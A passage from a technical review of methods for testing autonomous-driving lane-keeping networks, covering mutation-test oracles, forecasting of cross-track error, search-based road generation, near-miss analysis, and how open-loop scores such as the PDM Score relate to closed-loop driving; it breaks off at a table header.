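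Chauffeur evidently varies its speed more than DAVE-2 does, without driving badly enough to crash or cross a line. Its mutants probably vary their speed more too, which would explain why adding speed variability to the oracle raised the number of mutants caught from 2 to 33. The oracle was largely detecting differences from DAVE-2's driving.

In the next column, which allows one false alarm on DAVE-2, the four-measure oracle's false alarms on Chauffeur fell from seven to none, and the number of mutants it caught fell from 33 to 2. This is unexpected, because allowing a false alarm lets thresholds go lower, which should make the oracle stricter or leave it unchanged. At least one threshold must therefore have ended up above DAVE-2's worst value.

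Only one measure has to raise the alarm for each mutant in each sector, so if braking already does so, the solver can set the threshold for speed variability arbitrarily high. Many sets of thresholds are then equally good on DAVE-2 but behave differently on another model, and the published results depend partly on which set the solver happened to return. A rule for breaking ties, such as always taking the lowest permitted threshold, would make the results easier to reproduce.

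The solver may not have found the best solutions either. For the two-measure oracle, it dropped 41 optional conditions when one false alarm was allowed and 105 when three were allowed. An exact solver would have dropped no more conditions under the looser limit than under the stricter one.

### Choosing a setting in advance

Jahangirova and colleagues report that their oracles caught every mutant of DAVE-2, so the data used to set the thresholds gave little reason to prefer one setting over another. With the natural setting, which allows no false alarms in that data, oracles using up to three measures caught at most two mutants of Chauffeur. Those using four or more failed the healthy Chauffeur model in at least a quarter of sectors.

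The favourable settings stand out only in the results on Chauffeur. Picking the best of 28 settings from the test results makes the method look better than it would be in use, because a tester with a new model doesn't have those results. Testing a third model could have shown whether a setting such as two measures with three allowed false alarms generally works well.

Even for the same model, a threshold at its worst value guarantees no false alarms only on the laps that set it. If a model drives *k* reference laps and then one more under the same conditions, the worst value of a measure is equally likely to fall on any of those laps. The chance that the new lap exceeds the threshold is therefore

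$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With one reference lap, that chance is 50% for each measure. Lowering it to 5% takes 19 reference laps, and an oracle with seven measures could need up to 139. In a simulator that repeats runs almost exactly, most of these violations would be tiny, so a small margin might prevent them. *MarMot* (2023) uses such a margin in a system that monitors steering networks while they drive. The system tracks uncertainty scores instead of driving-quality measures, and its thresholds are 10% above the highest scores in reference recordings.

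### Later work keeps the measures but not the thresholds

No one appears to have published a replication of the threshold experiment. Researchers still use some of the measures, but mostly for comparison. When Biagiola and colleagues compared simulators, they graded each test by its maximum cross-track error and averaged the errors over similar roads. They cited earlier evidence that this measure captures degraded driving, but did not set a value at which driving becomes unacceptable.

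*XMutant* (2025) describes a method that alters roads, rather than networks, to make DAVE-2 fail in the Udacity simulator. The team measured how much each alteration changed the maximum cross-track error and the overall size of the steering commands. Over 6,622 before-and-after pairs, the new method made driving significantly worse, while altering roads at random did not. Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem of Chauffeur's different driving style. But a sharper bend needs more steering even from a perfect driver, so the change in cross-track error is more convincing evidence of worse driving.

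Researchers usually still use the off-road label to make the final decision on whether a test failed. *XMutant* counts a failure only when the car leaves the drivable lanes, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) describes this kind of rule as widely used in simulated tests.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports an exception. In its tests of a DAVE-2-type model on a real car, a run could fail on steering alone. The team recorded an "erratic start" if the steering command jumped by more than 0.3 between consecutive frames just after the start. This fixed cut-off is easier to defend than seven thresholds learned from another model, but it covers only one obvious fault.

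### Detecting damage without predicting failure

All 33 test mutants finished their lap without crashing or crossing a line, so the experiment shows, at best, that thresholds can detect damage before it causes a lane departure on an easy track. It can't show whether the mutants the oracle caught were closer to failing than the ones it missed.

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) distinguishes two ways a test can kill a mutant. A test "weakly kills" a mutant if the mutant's steering or throttle differs from the original's but the safety outcome is the same. It "strongly kills" the mutant if the difference leads to a safety violation that the original avoided. By these definitions, Jahangirova and colleagues' oracles killed their mutants only weakly.

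Shin proposes that once a test has weakly killed a mutant, the tester should look for a scenario that strongly kills it. For the 33 Chauffeur mutants, that could mean testing on narrower roads or in bad weather. If the 24 mutants that the seven-measure oracle caught left the road more often in those tests than the nine it missed, the oracle's alarms would have some value in predicting safety failures. With only nine missed mutants, though, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

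Studies of ordinary software have found that tests which catch simple artificial faults also tend to catch more complex real ones, but Shin points out that researchers have yet to establish this for driving systems. Shin also warns that some simulators don't repeat a run exactly, so a difference between a mutant and its original may be noise unless the tester runs both several times.

Results from damaged images rather than damaged networks give some reason for caution. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports 50 runs of a version of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator under each of 33 kinds of image disturbance. It gives the average jitter for the runs that finished, defining jitter as the rate of change of cross-track error relative to the lane's width. Without disturbance, jitter was 2.8%. Under motion blur it rose to 46%, yet the car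 never left the road, although it ran out of time in eight runs. Under artificial snow, jitter was only 13.8%, but the car left the road in 35 of 50 runs.

Across all 33 disturbances, jitter is nearly uncorrelated with the number of departures (about −0.16). This comparison is somewhat biased against jitter as a predictor because it leaves out the runs that failed. Under snow, the 15 runs that did not fail probably had the easiest roads or the lightest snow. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026), a lecture by one of Jahangirova's co-authors, presents departures, time-outs and jitter from this experiment as separate results.

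Jahangirova and colleagues could have run a more direct test on the 39 mutants they removed. Each one eventually crashed or crossed a line, usually after driving at least part of the lap. The team could have checked whether the oracle marked any of the sectors just before that point as failures, and how often it did so for similar sectors when no crash or crossing followed.

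## Predicting failures from near-failures

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested prediction more directly than the mutant experiment did. They trained networks to forecast cross-track error a few seconds ahead and raised an alarm when the forecast passed a limit. Other researchers use near-failures to decide which simulated tests to run next. They want to know whether the car would fail if the road or traffic were slightly different, rather than whether it is about to fail.

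### Forecasting cross-track error

Sharifi and colleagues define a safety metric as the size of the cross-track error $e_t$ minus the permitted limit *L*:

$$y_t = |e_t| - L$$

When $y_t$ is negative, its magnitude is the distance the car has left before a violation. A value of zero or more is a violation. The forecasting network receives recent values of $y_t$, the lane-keeping model's recent steering commands and a description of the conditions, such as the type and intensity of the weather. It returns a probability distribution for $y$ at each of the next *h* seconds.

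The alarm uses the pessimistic end of that distribution. If $\hat{y}^{(q)}$ is the value that the network expects $y$ to stay below with probability *q*, the alarm sounds when

$$\max_{1\le j\le h}\hat{y}^{(q)}_{t+j} \ge 0$$

Suppose the limit is 5 metres and the network's median forecast (*q* = 0.5) puts the car at 4.4 metres, with a 0.5% chance of more than 5.2 metres. An alarm based on the median would not go off, but one based on the 99.5th percentile would.

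The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), one of the four networks the team compared, learns these percentiles using a penalty per unit of error of *q* for underestimates and 1 − *q* for overestimates. At the 99.5th percentile (*q* = 0.995), this penalizes underestimating the danger 199 times as heavily as overestimating it.

For lane keeping, the team reused 31 of the ThirdEye study's recorded laps. One lap was driven in clear weather, and ten each in fog, rain and snow of increasing intensity. The team cut the recordings wherever the car had left the track completely, dropped pieces shorter than 15 seconds and divided the long ones. This left 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. Each network received one value per second for the last three seconds and forecast the next three seconds. The table gives percentages averaged over 30 training runs.

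| Forecaster | Receives steering commands | Precision, median | Recall, median | Precision, 99.5th percentile | Recall, 99.5th percentile | *F*₃, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | Yes | 88.0 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 98.5 | 92.7 |
| MQCNN | Yes | 86.7 | 60.2 | 46.0 | 98.5 | 88.0 |
| Seq2Seq | Yes | 81.0 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 95.5 | 86.6 |
| DeepAR | No | 96.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 91.1 | 86.8 |

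With the median forecast, every network missed more than a third of the violations. The pessimistic forecast caught nearly all of them, but 39% to 54% of its alarms were false.

The scoring is fairer to near-failures than the scoring in the studies of predictors based on model uncertainty or camera images. The team set *L* at 5 metres, which leaves the car less than half a metre of room before the edge of this wide track. A car that drifts to 5.1 metres and recovers counts as a violation, and a warning of it counts as correct. An alarm in fog counts as false if no violation follows.

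The scores still overstate how well the networks performed. The team tested each network on the last fifth of every episode, about 3.5 seconds on average, and 34% of the episodes had a violation in that part. If a similar share of forecast windows had a violation, an alarm that was always on would have 34% precision and 100% recall. Its *F*₃ would be 84%, only slightly below the scores of three of the four networks. The fourth, TFT, did clearly better, but on the same assumption it raised false alarms in about a third of the windows without a violation.

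The networks had also trained on the earlier part of the same episodes, so the test doesn't show how they would perform on a new track. Recall here is calculated over windows rather than failures. The published error counts imply about 149 windows with a violation in 59 episodes, so most violations must have been counted more than once. An alarm one second before a violation counts as much as one three seconds before, although the team chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over.

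### How much is momentum

A car's cross-track error cannot jump, so a forecaster can do well by assuming that the car will keep drifting as it has been. The simplest version extends the last change in a straight line:

$$\hat{e}_{t+j} = e_t + j\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

If the last three values are 2.9, 3.5 and 4.1 metres, the error is growing by 0.6 metres a second. The formula predicts 4.7 metres after one second and 5.3 after two, so it would raise an alarm. The formula needs no training and closely resembles a rule that raises an alarm when time to line crossing falls below three seconds.

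Sharifi and colleagues did not compare their networks with this formula, or with the simpler forecast that the error will not change. They ruled out ARIMA, a standard family of statistical forecasting models, without testing it, because such models become slow and inaccurate on large, complex datasets. That reason is weak for lane keeping, where they had only 175 short episodes.

DeepAR receives only the past error and the conditions, not the steering commands, yet its median forecasts of the error were the most accurate of the four models. At the 95th percentile it had 71% precision and 80% recall, almost the same as Seq2Seq (73% and 79%), which does receive the commands. TFT caught more violations than DeepAR at the 97.5th percentile, with 95% recall against 84% at similar precision. The steering commands may explain that lead, but so may TFT's different design. Most of the models' forecasting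 skill probably comes from the past error and the weather.

The team's other test, on a simulated aircraft following a runway's centre line, has the same weakness on a larger scale. TFT predicted almost every violation of the 5-metre limit, with 92% precision. But the aircraft often kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. The error counts imply about 49,000 windows with a violation in roughly 1,040 runs, or 47 per run, although the tested part of a run averaged only about 40 seconds. Once over the limit, the aircraft evidently tended to stay there, so a forecast that nothing would change should also score very well.

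The team varied the time spans only for the aircraft. Extending the history from 3 to 27 seconds hardly improved the forecasts of its cross-track error, which fits the idea that the last few seconds contain most of the useful information. The forecasts were less accurate at 12 seconds ahead than at 3.

This is good evidence that a car near the edge and moving outwards is likely to reach it. It does not show whether weaving makes a departure more likely a minute later. A three-second history is too short to contain one full cycle of the four-second weave in the earlier example.

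### Searching for roads that cause departures

Test generators for lane keeping depend on near-failures because failures are rare and simulation is slow. A generator creates a road, runs the model on it and uses the result to choose which roads to test next. The off-road label provides little help with this choice because every road the car completes gets the same score. A fitness function based on cross-track error gives higher scores to roads on which the car came closer to leaving its lane.

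AsFault, which Gambi, Müller and Fraser (2019) describe in *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation*, builds road networks from straights, left turns and right turns. In a master's thesis on the method, Müller defines the fitness of a test as the greatest distance *d*(*t*) between the car and the lane centre during the run:

$$f = \max_t d(t)$$

AsFault generates tests with a genetic algorithm. It runs every test in a population, favours those with the highest fitness as parents, and swaps sections of their roads to produce the next generation, keeping the best test unchanged. AsFault caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing. This is indirect evidence that roads with large errors resemble roads that cause departures, because otherwise varying them would help little.

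Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, use the room left in the lane. For a lane of width *w*, a road's score is

$$\text{eval} = \min_t\left(\frac{w}{2} - d(t)\right)$$

This is the minimum boundary clearance without the allowance for the car's width, so it reaches zero only when the car's centre is on the lane's edge and half the car is already outside.

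The tool DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar roads, one that the model completes and one that it doesn't. It scores each road by how many metres the car has left before it leaves its lane, and the score is negative if the car does leave. The first fitness function multiplies the two scores, and the search minimises the product. If the car has 0.3 metres left on one road and 0.2 on the other, the product is 0.06. If a small change to the second road takes the car 0.1 metres out of its lane, the product becomes negative. DeepJanus then sets it to −1, the best possible value, because the model now completes one road and fails on the other. A second fitness function rewards pairs whose two roads are similar to each other but different from those in pairs already found.

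The team ran DeepJanus on two networks with the DAVE-2 design in the BeamNG simulator. One was trained on a single wavy road, and the other on that road plus 30 more varied ones. Near-failures helped to find each network's boundary, the point where it starts to fail. The poorly trained network's boundary included many ordinary roads. The better network's boundary consisted almost entirely of roads with bends too tight for US highway guidelines, which set a minimum radius of 47 feet (14 metres) at the test speed of 15 miles per hour. The boundary therefore distinguished the better network from the worse one.

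Running the simulator for every candidate road takes time. *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) uses the same kind of fitness function but estimates the car's deviation with a simplified model of its motion. The search can then only find roads whose shape is hard to drive, because the simplified model doesn't have the tested network's weaknesses.

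### Guiding a search by driving quality

Distance from the lane centre covers only one kind of near-failure. DriveFuzz, a tool that Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) present in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, uses a broader score to test complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Fuzzing means altering a program's inputs over and over to find ones that make it fail. DriveFuzz adds vehicles, pedestrians and slippery patches to a scenario, and changes the weather. If no run in a batch ends in a collision, a traffic violation or a stuck car, it keeps the scenario with the worst driving and alters that one further. The score is

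$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

Each *n* is the number of frames with one of five events: hard acceleration, hard braking, a hard turn, oversteer or understeer. The last term is an adjustable constant *c* divided by the smallest distance to another road user. Acceleration or braking counts as hard at 0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity or more, enough to go from 0 to 60 miles per hour in under five seconds. Because the score counts frames, it also depends on the frame rate and the length of the run.

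A car understeers when its front tyres lose grip and it turns less than the driver steers. It oversteers when its rear tyres lose grip and it turns more. DriveFuzz estimates both by applying fuzzy logic to the steering angle, forward speed, sideways acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates). Fuzzy logic gives a statement such as "the steering angle is large" a degree of truth between 0 and 1. DriveFuzz counts the frames in which the resulting level of oversteer or understeer is at least 0.4. Unlike measures of position and steering, these indicators respond to a loss of grip.

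Kim and colleagues tested the understeer indicator by putting a slippery patch at a junction. The car reached the patch at frame 150, and the indicator registered understeer at frames 177, 178 and 197. The car slid off the patch at frame 220 and ran onto the pavement just afterwards. The warning came before the car ran onto the pavement, but this was a single run designed to produce understeer.

DriveFuzz also compared the search with and without the score. Each version tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in three six-hour runs from the same starting scenario. DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours with the score and 10 without it. This comparison isolates the value of guidance better than AsFault's comparison with random testing, although three runs from one starting scenario are not many.

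The result is weaker evidence about lane keeping than it appears from the numbers, because all 19 misbehaviours came from three faults in Autoware, each a failure to avoid a collision with a moving object. The search might have found them using the distance term alone. Kim and colleagues did not test the terms separately, so we can't tell whether oversteer or hard turns contributed.

DriveFuzz's best example of how the other terms help involves CARLA's own driving system. When the car slipped, the system kept accelerating to reach its target speed, and the car lurched out of control once it regained grip. DriveFuzz found this failure by placing slippery patches where they caused the most oversteer and hard acceleration. A search that only tried to bring vehicles closer together would not have favored those locations.

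A car can also fail while scoring well. Kim and colleagues give the example of a fake curved lane painted on a straight road. A car that follows it smoothly on to the pavement scores well until it leaves the real lane. They suggest adding a measure of how closely the car follows its original plan, which would make the score more like cross-track error.

### Near-misses between vehicles

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near-failures in runs where nothing went wrong. These are moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path, or would have come within two metres after a small change in the car's speed or direction. Foresee ranks these moments by risk, extracts a few seconds around each of the riskiest, and reruns each segment four times with a small change, such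 as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

The team tested two end-to-end driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in CARLA. They compared Foresee with choosing segments at random and with ranking them using SelfOracle. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with up to four ten-second segments per run.

| System | Random choice | SelfOracle | Foresee |
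|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |

Near-misses helped predict failures. For InterFuser, about 8% of Foresee's reruns ended in a collision, compared with 3% of reruns of randomly chosen segments. The advantage for Transfuser was much smaller. Ranking by risk also found more collisions than simply selecting vehicles that came close, with 0.34 per InterFuser segment instead of 0.09.

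Near-misses did not account for all the failures. Testing a segment around every second of InterFuser's runs revealed 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found about 40% as many in 6.4 hours. Near-misses were also useful after DriveFuzz, a search guided by driving quality. Two rounds of DriveFuzz found 33 failures on InterFuser's routes, and Foresee found another 31 on routes where DriveFuzz had found none.

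Naziri and Stocco then used data from the exhaustive search to ask which features of a near-miss are associated with failure. For each type of traffic scenario, they trained a classifier on the smallest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. Recall was between 0.64 and 0.86, except in right turns across traffic, where it was 0.31. Precision was between 0.12 and 0.41. They do not report what share of near-misses led to a failure, so it's hard to say how far even a precision of 0.41 is above chance.

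No single extreme value identified the failures. Some followed near-misses in which the vehicles were more than 30 seconds from colliding at their current speeds. Others occurred when two vehicles were within 3.3 metres but hardly moving relative to each other. A fixed threshold on time to collision would have missed the first kind. A threshold on time to line crossing could miss lane-keeping failures in the same way, as with the offset car in the earlier example.

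### Oscillations that grew until the car left its lane

Foresee also found failures that began with poor steering. In tests on Apollo, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, it found 30 failures in runs that had originally gone well. In 21 of them the car hit an object such as a wall, pole or bench.

Naziri and Stocco trace most of these collisions to one sequence. A nearby vehicle moves into Apollo's lane, and Apollo's planner plots a sharper path to avoid it. The control module overcorrects while following that path, so the car starts to wobble. The wobble can grow until the car drifts out of its lane and hits something at the roadside.

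This is the clearest case here of weaving that turns into a departure, but it only describes what happened and doesn't test prediction. Naziri and Stocco do not report how long the wobble lasted or how often similar wobbles died out. They also attribute it partly to how the planner and controller interact, so the same failure may not occur in end-to-end models.

The case does suggest that the growth of a car's swings may matter more than their size. Suppose a car swings 0.2 metres to one side of its line, then to the other, and each swing is 30% larger than the last. In the lane from the earlier example, the car has 0.85 metres on either side. The fifth swing after the first reaches 0.74 metres, and the sixth would reach 0.97, taking the car out of its lane. At two seconds per swing, that takes about 12 seconds. A car that steadily swings 0.4 metres each way has a larger standard deviation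 of lateral position at the start but never leaves its lane. The ratio of each swing to the one before would distinguish the two cars early, while the standard deviation would at first wrongly rank the steady car as the more likely to fail.

### Why low precision suits choosing tests

If 50 of 1,000 ten-second segments of simulated driving would produce a failure when a tester altered them slightly, a predictor with 80% recall and 20% precision would flag 200 segments, including 40 of the 50. Both values are within the range of Foresee's classifiers.

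Rerunning all 1,000 segments would find 50 failures, or 20 runs per failure. Rerunning only the 200 flagged segments would find 40, or five runs per failure. The 160 false flags would take about 80 minutes of computer time if each run took half a minute, the average for Foresee's ten-second segments. The tester can look for the ten missed failures in some other way.

Now suppose the same predictor controls the brakes, and the 50 segments would end in a failure without any alteration. Ten of those failures still happen, and the car brakes needlessly 160 times over the 1,000 segments. These add up to 2.8 hours of driving, so it brakes needlessly about once a minute, and each time the vehicle behind might hit it. If the predictor only warns a driver, the driver will probably soon ignore the warnings.

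Even this comparison is generous to the braking system, because failures on the road are much rarer than one segment in 20. If *b* is the share of segments that end in a failure, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of safe segments that set off an alarm, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In the example, *f* is 160 out of 950, or 17%. If only one segment in 10,000 ended in a failure and *r* and *f* stayed the same, about one alarm in 2,100 would be correct. The forecasters' precision of 46% to 61% in the lane-keeping test would also fall if violations were rarer, since a third of the episodes in that test contained one. A predictor used to brake a car needs a very low false alarm rate in ordinary driving, and neither Sharifi and colleagues nor Naziri and Stocco measured that rate separately.

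## Whether scores on recorded driving predict closed-loop results

Forecasters and test generators require runs in which the model drives. An open-loop test avoids such runs by scoring the model on recorded driving, but it is a useful substitute only if models that score better also drive better.

### Steering error and completed trips

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and tested each one by having it drive in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in depth, loss function, and the kind and amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours). Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". It chose only the steering angle, while a programmed expert controlled the throttle and brake.

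The team tested each network at several points in its training, in a town and weather that its training data did not include. In closed loop, the network attempted 25 trips among moving obstacles, and in open loop it predicted the expert's steering on recorded images. The table shows how strongly the prediction error correlated with the share of trips completed. Larger errors went with fewer completed trips, so the table omits the minus signs.

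| Error measure | Recorded images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Classification error | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |

Mean squared error, which most of these networks learned to minimise, accounted for only 15% of the variation in success on ordinary recordings. Mean absolute error gives less weight to rare large mistakes and did better. The last two measures count wrong commands instead of averaging the size of the errors. Classification error sorts each angle into left, straight or right and counts the frames in which the network picks the wrong one. Thresholded relative error counts the frames in which

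$$|\hat{\theta}_j - \theta_j| \ge \alpha\,|\theta_j|$$

so it tolerates a larger error in a sharp bend than on a nearly straight road.

Changing the recordings improved predictions of closed-loop results more than changing the measure did. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images can be used to test whether a network can recover when the car is pointed off course. These images are similar to the side views in DAVE-2's training data.

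These correlations are less precise than their two decimal places imply. For each plot, the team dropped the half of the results with the worst open-loop error, so the error measures were probably compared on different sets of networks. Dropping the worst half also tends to weaken a correlation. With only 25 trips, a network that completes half of them on average can easily score 10 percentage points higher or lower by chance.

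In a more practical test, the team also checked whether the version of a model with the lowest open-loop error was the best driver. It did this for six design choices, such as the loss function, in each of two towns, which gave 12 cases. The version with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in 6 cases, and the version with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best in 10. Each case had two to four candidates, so picking at random would have been right in about four cases.

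### Same error, different driving

Codevilla and colleagues examined two networks with similar open-loop error. One had trained on the front camera alone with squared error, the other on three cameras with absolute error. The first could drive straight for a while but crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second completed most of its trials. In the unfamiliar town, two networks both had a mean squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

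An average error does not show when the mistakes happen. Suppose a car takes a right-angle bend at 20 km/h, and the network steers by the right amount but half a second late. The car travels 2.8 metres too far before turning and, unless the network corrects this, ends up that far outside its intended line on the new road, probably off the road or in another lane.

If the bend needs 10 degrees of steering, the late network is wrong by 10 degrees for half a second at each end of the bend. Over a one-minute recording with no other mistakes, its mean absolute error is 0.17 degrees and its mean squared error is 1.7. A network that is wrong by 1.5 degrees in every frame, alternating between left and right, scores worse on both measures (1.5 and 2.25), although the car would barely leave its line.

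Errors in the same direction also add up, as the constant steering error in the earlier example did. Codevilla and colleagues tried to capture this by summing the signed errors over *T* steps, weighted by the car's speed *v*, before taking the size:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\theta_{j+t}-\hat{\theta}_{j+t})\,v_{j+t}\right|$$

To their surprise, this did not improve the correlation, probably because the sum includes errors that the network might have corrected in a closed loop and leaves out errors on views that the expert never saw.

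### Which violations open-loop tests miss

Ul Haq and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests one scenario at a time. In the open-loop test, the simulator's autopilot drove and the steering network only predicted the steering angle for each recorded image. In the closed-loop test, the network drove the same scenario itself. They accepted an open-loop result if the mean absolute error was below 2.5 degrees, and a closed-loop result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

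The first study by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues used 50 scenarios and two networks. Their 2021 paper, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, extended it to 90 scenarios and a third network.

| Study and network | Failed in closed loop | Of these, acceptable in open loop | Failed only in open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Autumn | 46 of 50 | 22 | 0 |
| First study, Chauffeur | 41 of 50 | 17 | 0 |
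| Extended study, Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 | 1 |
| Extended study, Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 | 0 |
| Extended study, Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 | 1 |

The third column counts the violations that the open-loop tests missed. The tests made the opposite mistake, predicting a violation that did not occur, only twice. Both times, the car came close to the limit, and the team concluded that it would have exceeded the limit on a longer road.

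In the extended study, 97% of the cases with a large open-loop error failed in closed loop, but 83% of all cases failed too. Predicting failure every time would therefore have been right in 83% of cases, while the open-loop verdict was right in 44%.

The 2.5-degree limit may explain many of the misses. The team chose it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways over 22.5 metres, which takes 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car's heading is off by 2.5 degrees. But if the front wheels are off by 2.5 degrees, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase follows a curve and ends up about four metres to the side, so an error of 0.6 degrees would be enough to move it one metre. In one of the team's examples, the car strayed more than 1.5 metres although every error was below one degree. The team notes that halving the limit changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements.

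Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which a tester could trust results from recorded driving. After more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation, the best rule they found predicted agreement with closed-loop tests correctly only 71% of the time. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the two kinds of test disagreed in about 95% of scenarios for Autumn and slightly less than half for Chauffeur.

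### Looking only at the seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that averaging over whole scenarios had hidden the errors. They retrained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive the Donkey Car and its simulated copy, then made them fail by corrupting the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog. They calculated the steering error over only the three seconds before the car left the road. For the correct steering angle, they used the label of the most similar training image from the same part of the track.

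In simulation, this method missed 2 of 18 failures for Autumn and none of 18 for Chauffeur, with no false alarms. When the team instead averaged errors over whole runs, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, they missed 11 failures for Autumn and 9 for Chauffeur. Large errors preceded most of the failures, but averaging had diluted them.

But this doesn't make an open-loop test a good predictor, because the method only explains failures that a closed-loop test has already found. A tester can't select the last three seconds before a failure until the network has driven and failed, and the images in that window come from the failed drive.

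The good scores also have a simpler possible explanation. All the failed runs had corrupted images and all the successful ones had clean images, so a large error may show only that an image was corrupted. Grewal and colleagues' failure predictors had the same problem with snow and fog. A stronger test would include runs with corrupted images in which the car stayed on the road.

### How the PDM Score works

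For networks that output a path instead of a steering angle, the traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this measure penalises reasonable alternatives. A plan to wait behind a parked van may be as safe as the driver's decision to pass it, but the two paths will be many metres apart.

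*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that instead simulates what would happen if the car followed its plan. The network plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. A controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan, and a simple model calculates how the car would move. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The network plans only once, so this is still an open-loop test.

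The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score. Its name comes from a rule-based planner that used the same scoring function to choose between possible paths. With the weights that *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives, the score for one scene is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress along the route, TTC for time to collision, and C for comfort. Each term runs from 0 to 1. EP measures progress against a safe upper limit estimated by the rule-based planner.

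A comfortable plan that stays on the road, keeps a safe distance and makes 80% of the possible progress gets a PDM Score of 0.92. If the same plan leaves the drivable area, it scores zero. The PDM Score therefore includes an off-road label, but that label applies to a four-second plan.

The benchmark scores each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to terms averaged across scenes. Suppose the plan for one scene causes a collision, the plan for another leaves the road, and both are otherwise perfect. Each scene scores zero, so the average score is zero. But NC and DAC each average 0.5, and applying the formula to those averages would give 0.25.

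The extended version adds terms for driving in the right direction (DDC), obeying traffic lights (TL), lane keeping (LK) and extended comfort (EC):

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TL}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{C}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The planner gets full marks for a term if the human driver broke that term's rule in the same scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes that the lane-keeping term does not apply at junctions. Failing the lane-keeping term removes at most an eighth of the score. Under the half-metre, two-second limit described earlier, a car passes if it weaves 45 cm to each side but fails if it stays 60 cm off-centre.

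Extended comfort compares successive plans and penalises abrupt changes in acceleration and jerk between them. Such consistency may matter in closed-loop driving. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined several planners with networks that predict other road users' movements. More accurate predictions did not always improve closed-loop driving, which also depended on how consistent the predictions were over time. With some networks that had up to 86% fewer parameters, the planners drove as well as with the full-sized ones, or better.

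The extended score also has a second stage, which tests the planner on artificial views from places where the car might be four seconds later. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes it, views closer to the end of the original plan get more weight:

$$\text{final score} = S_1\sum_j w_j\,S_{2,j}$$

Here $S_1$ is the score for the original scene, $S_{2,j}$ is the score for follow-up view *j*, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Like Codevilla and colleagues' side cameras, the second stage puts the network in positions the human driver never reached.

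*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this two-stage score correlated strongly with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, another simulator, especially among planners that use learned networks. But the closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds, the same as the two stages combined, which left little time for errors to build up.

### The PDM Score against longer routes

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used a harder target. They collected published results for planners that had been through both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of a route that the car completes by a penalty for each infraction, then averages over routes:

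$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i\prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

RC is route completion. The penalty factor *p* is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

Eight planners had complete results. The NAVSIM columns below are percentages.

| Planner | PDM Score | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Driving Score |
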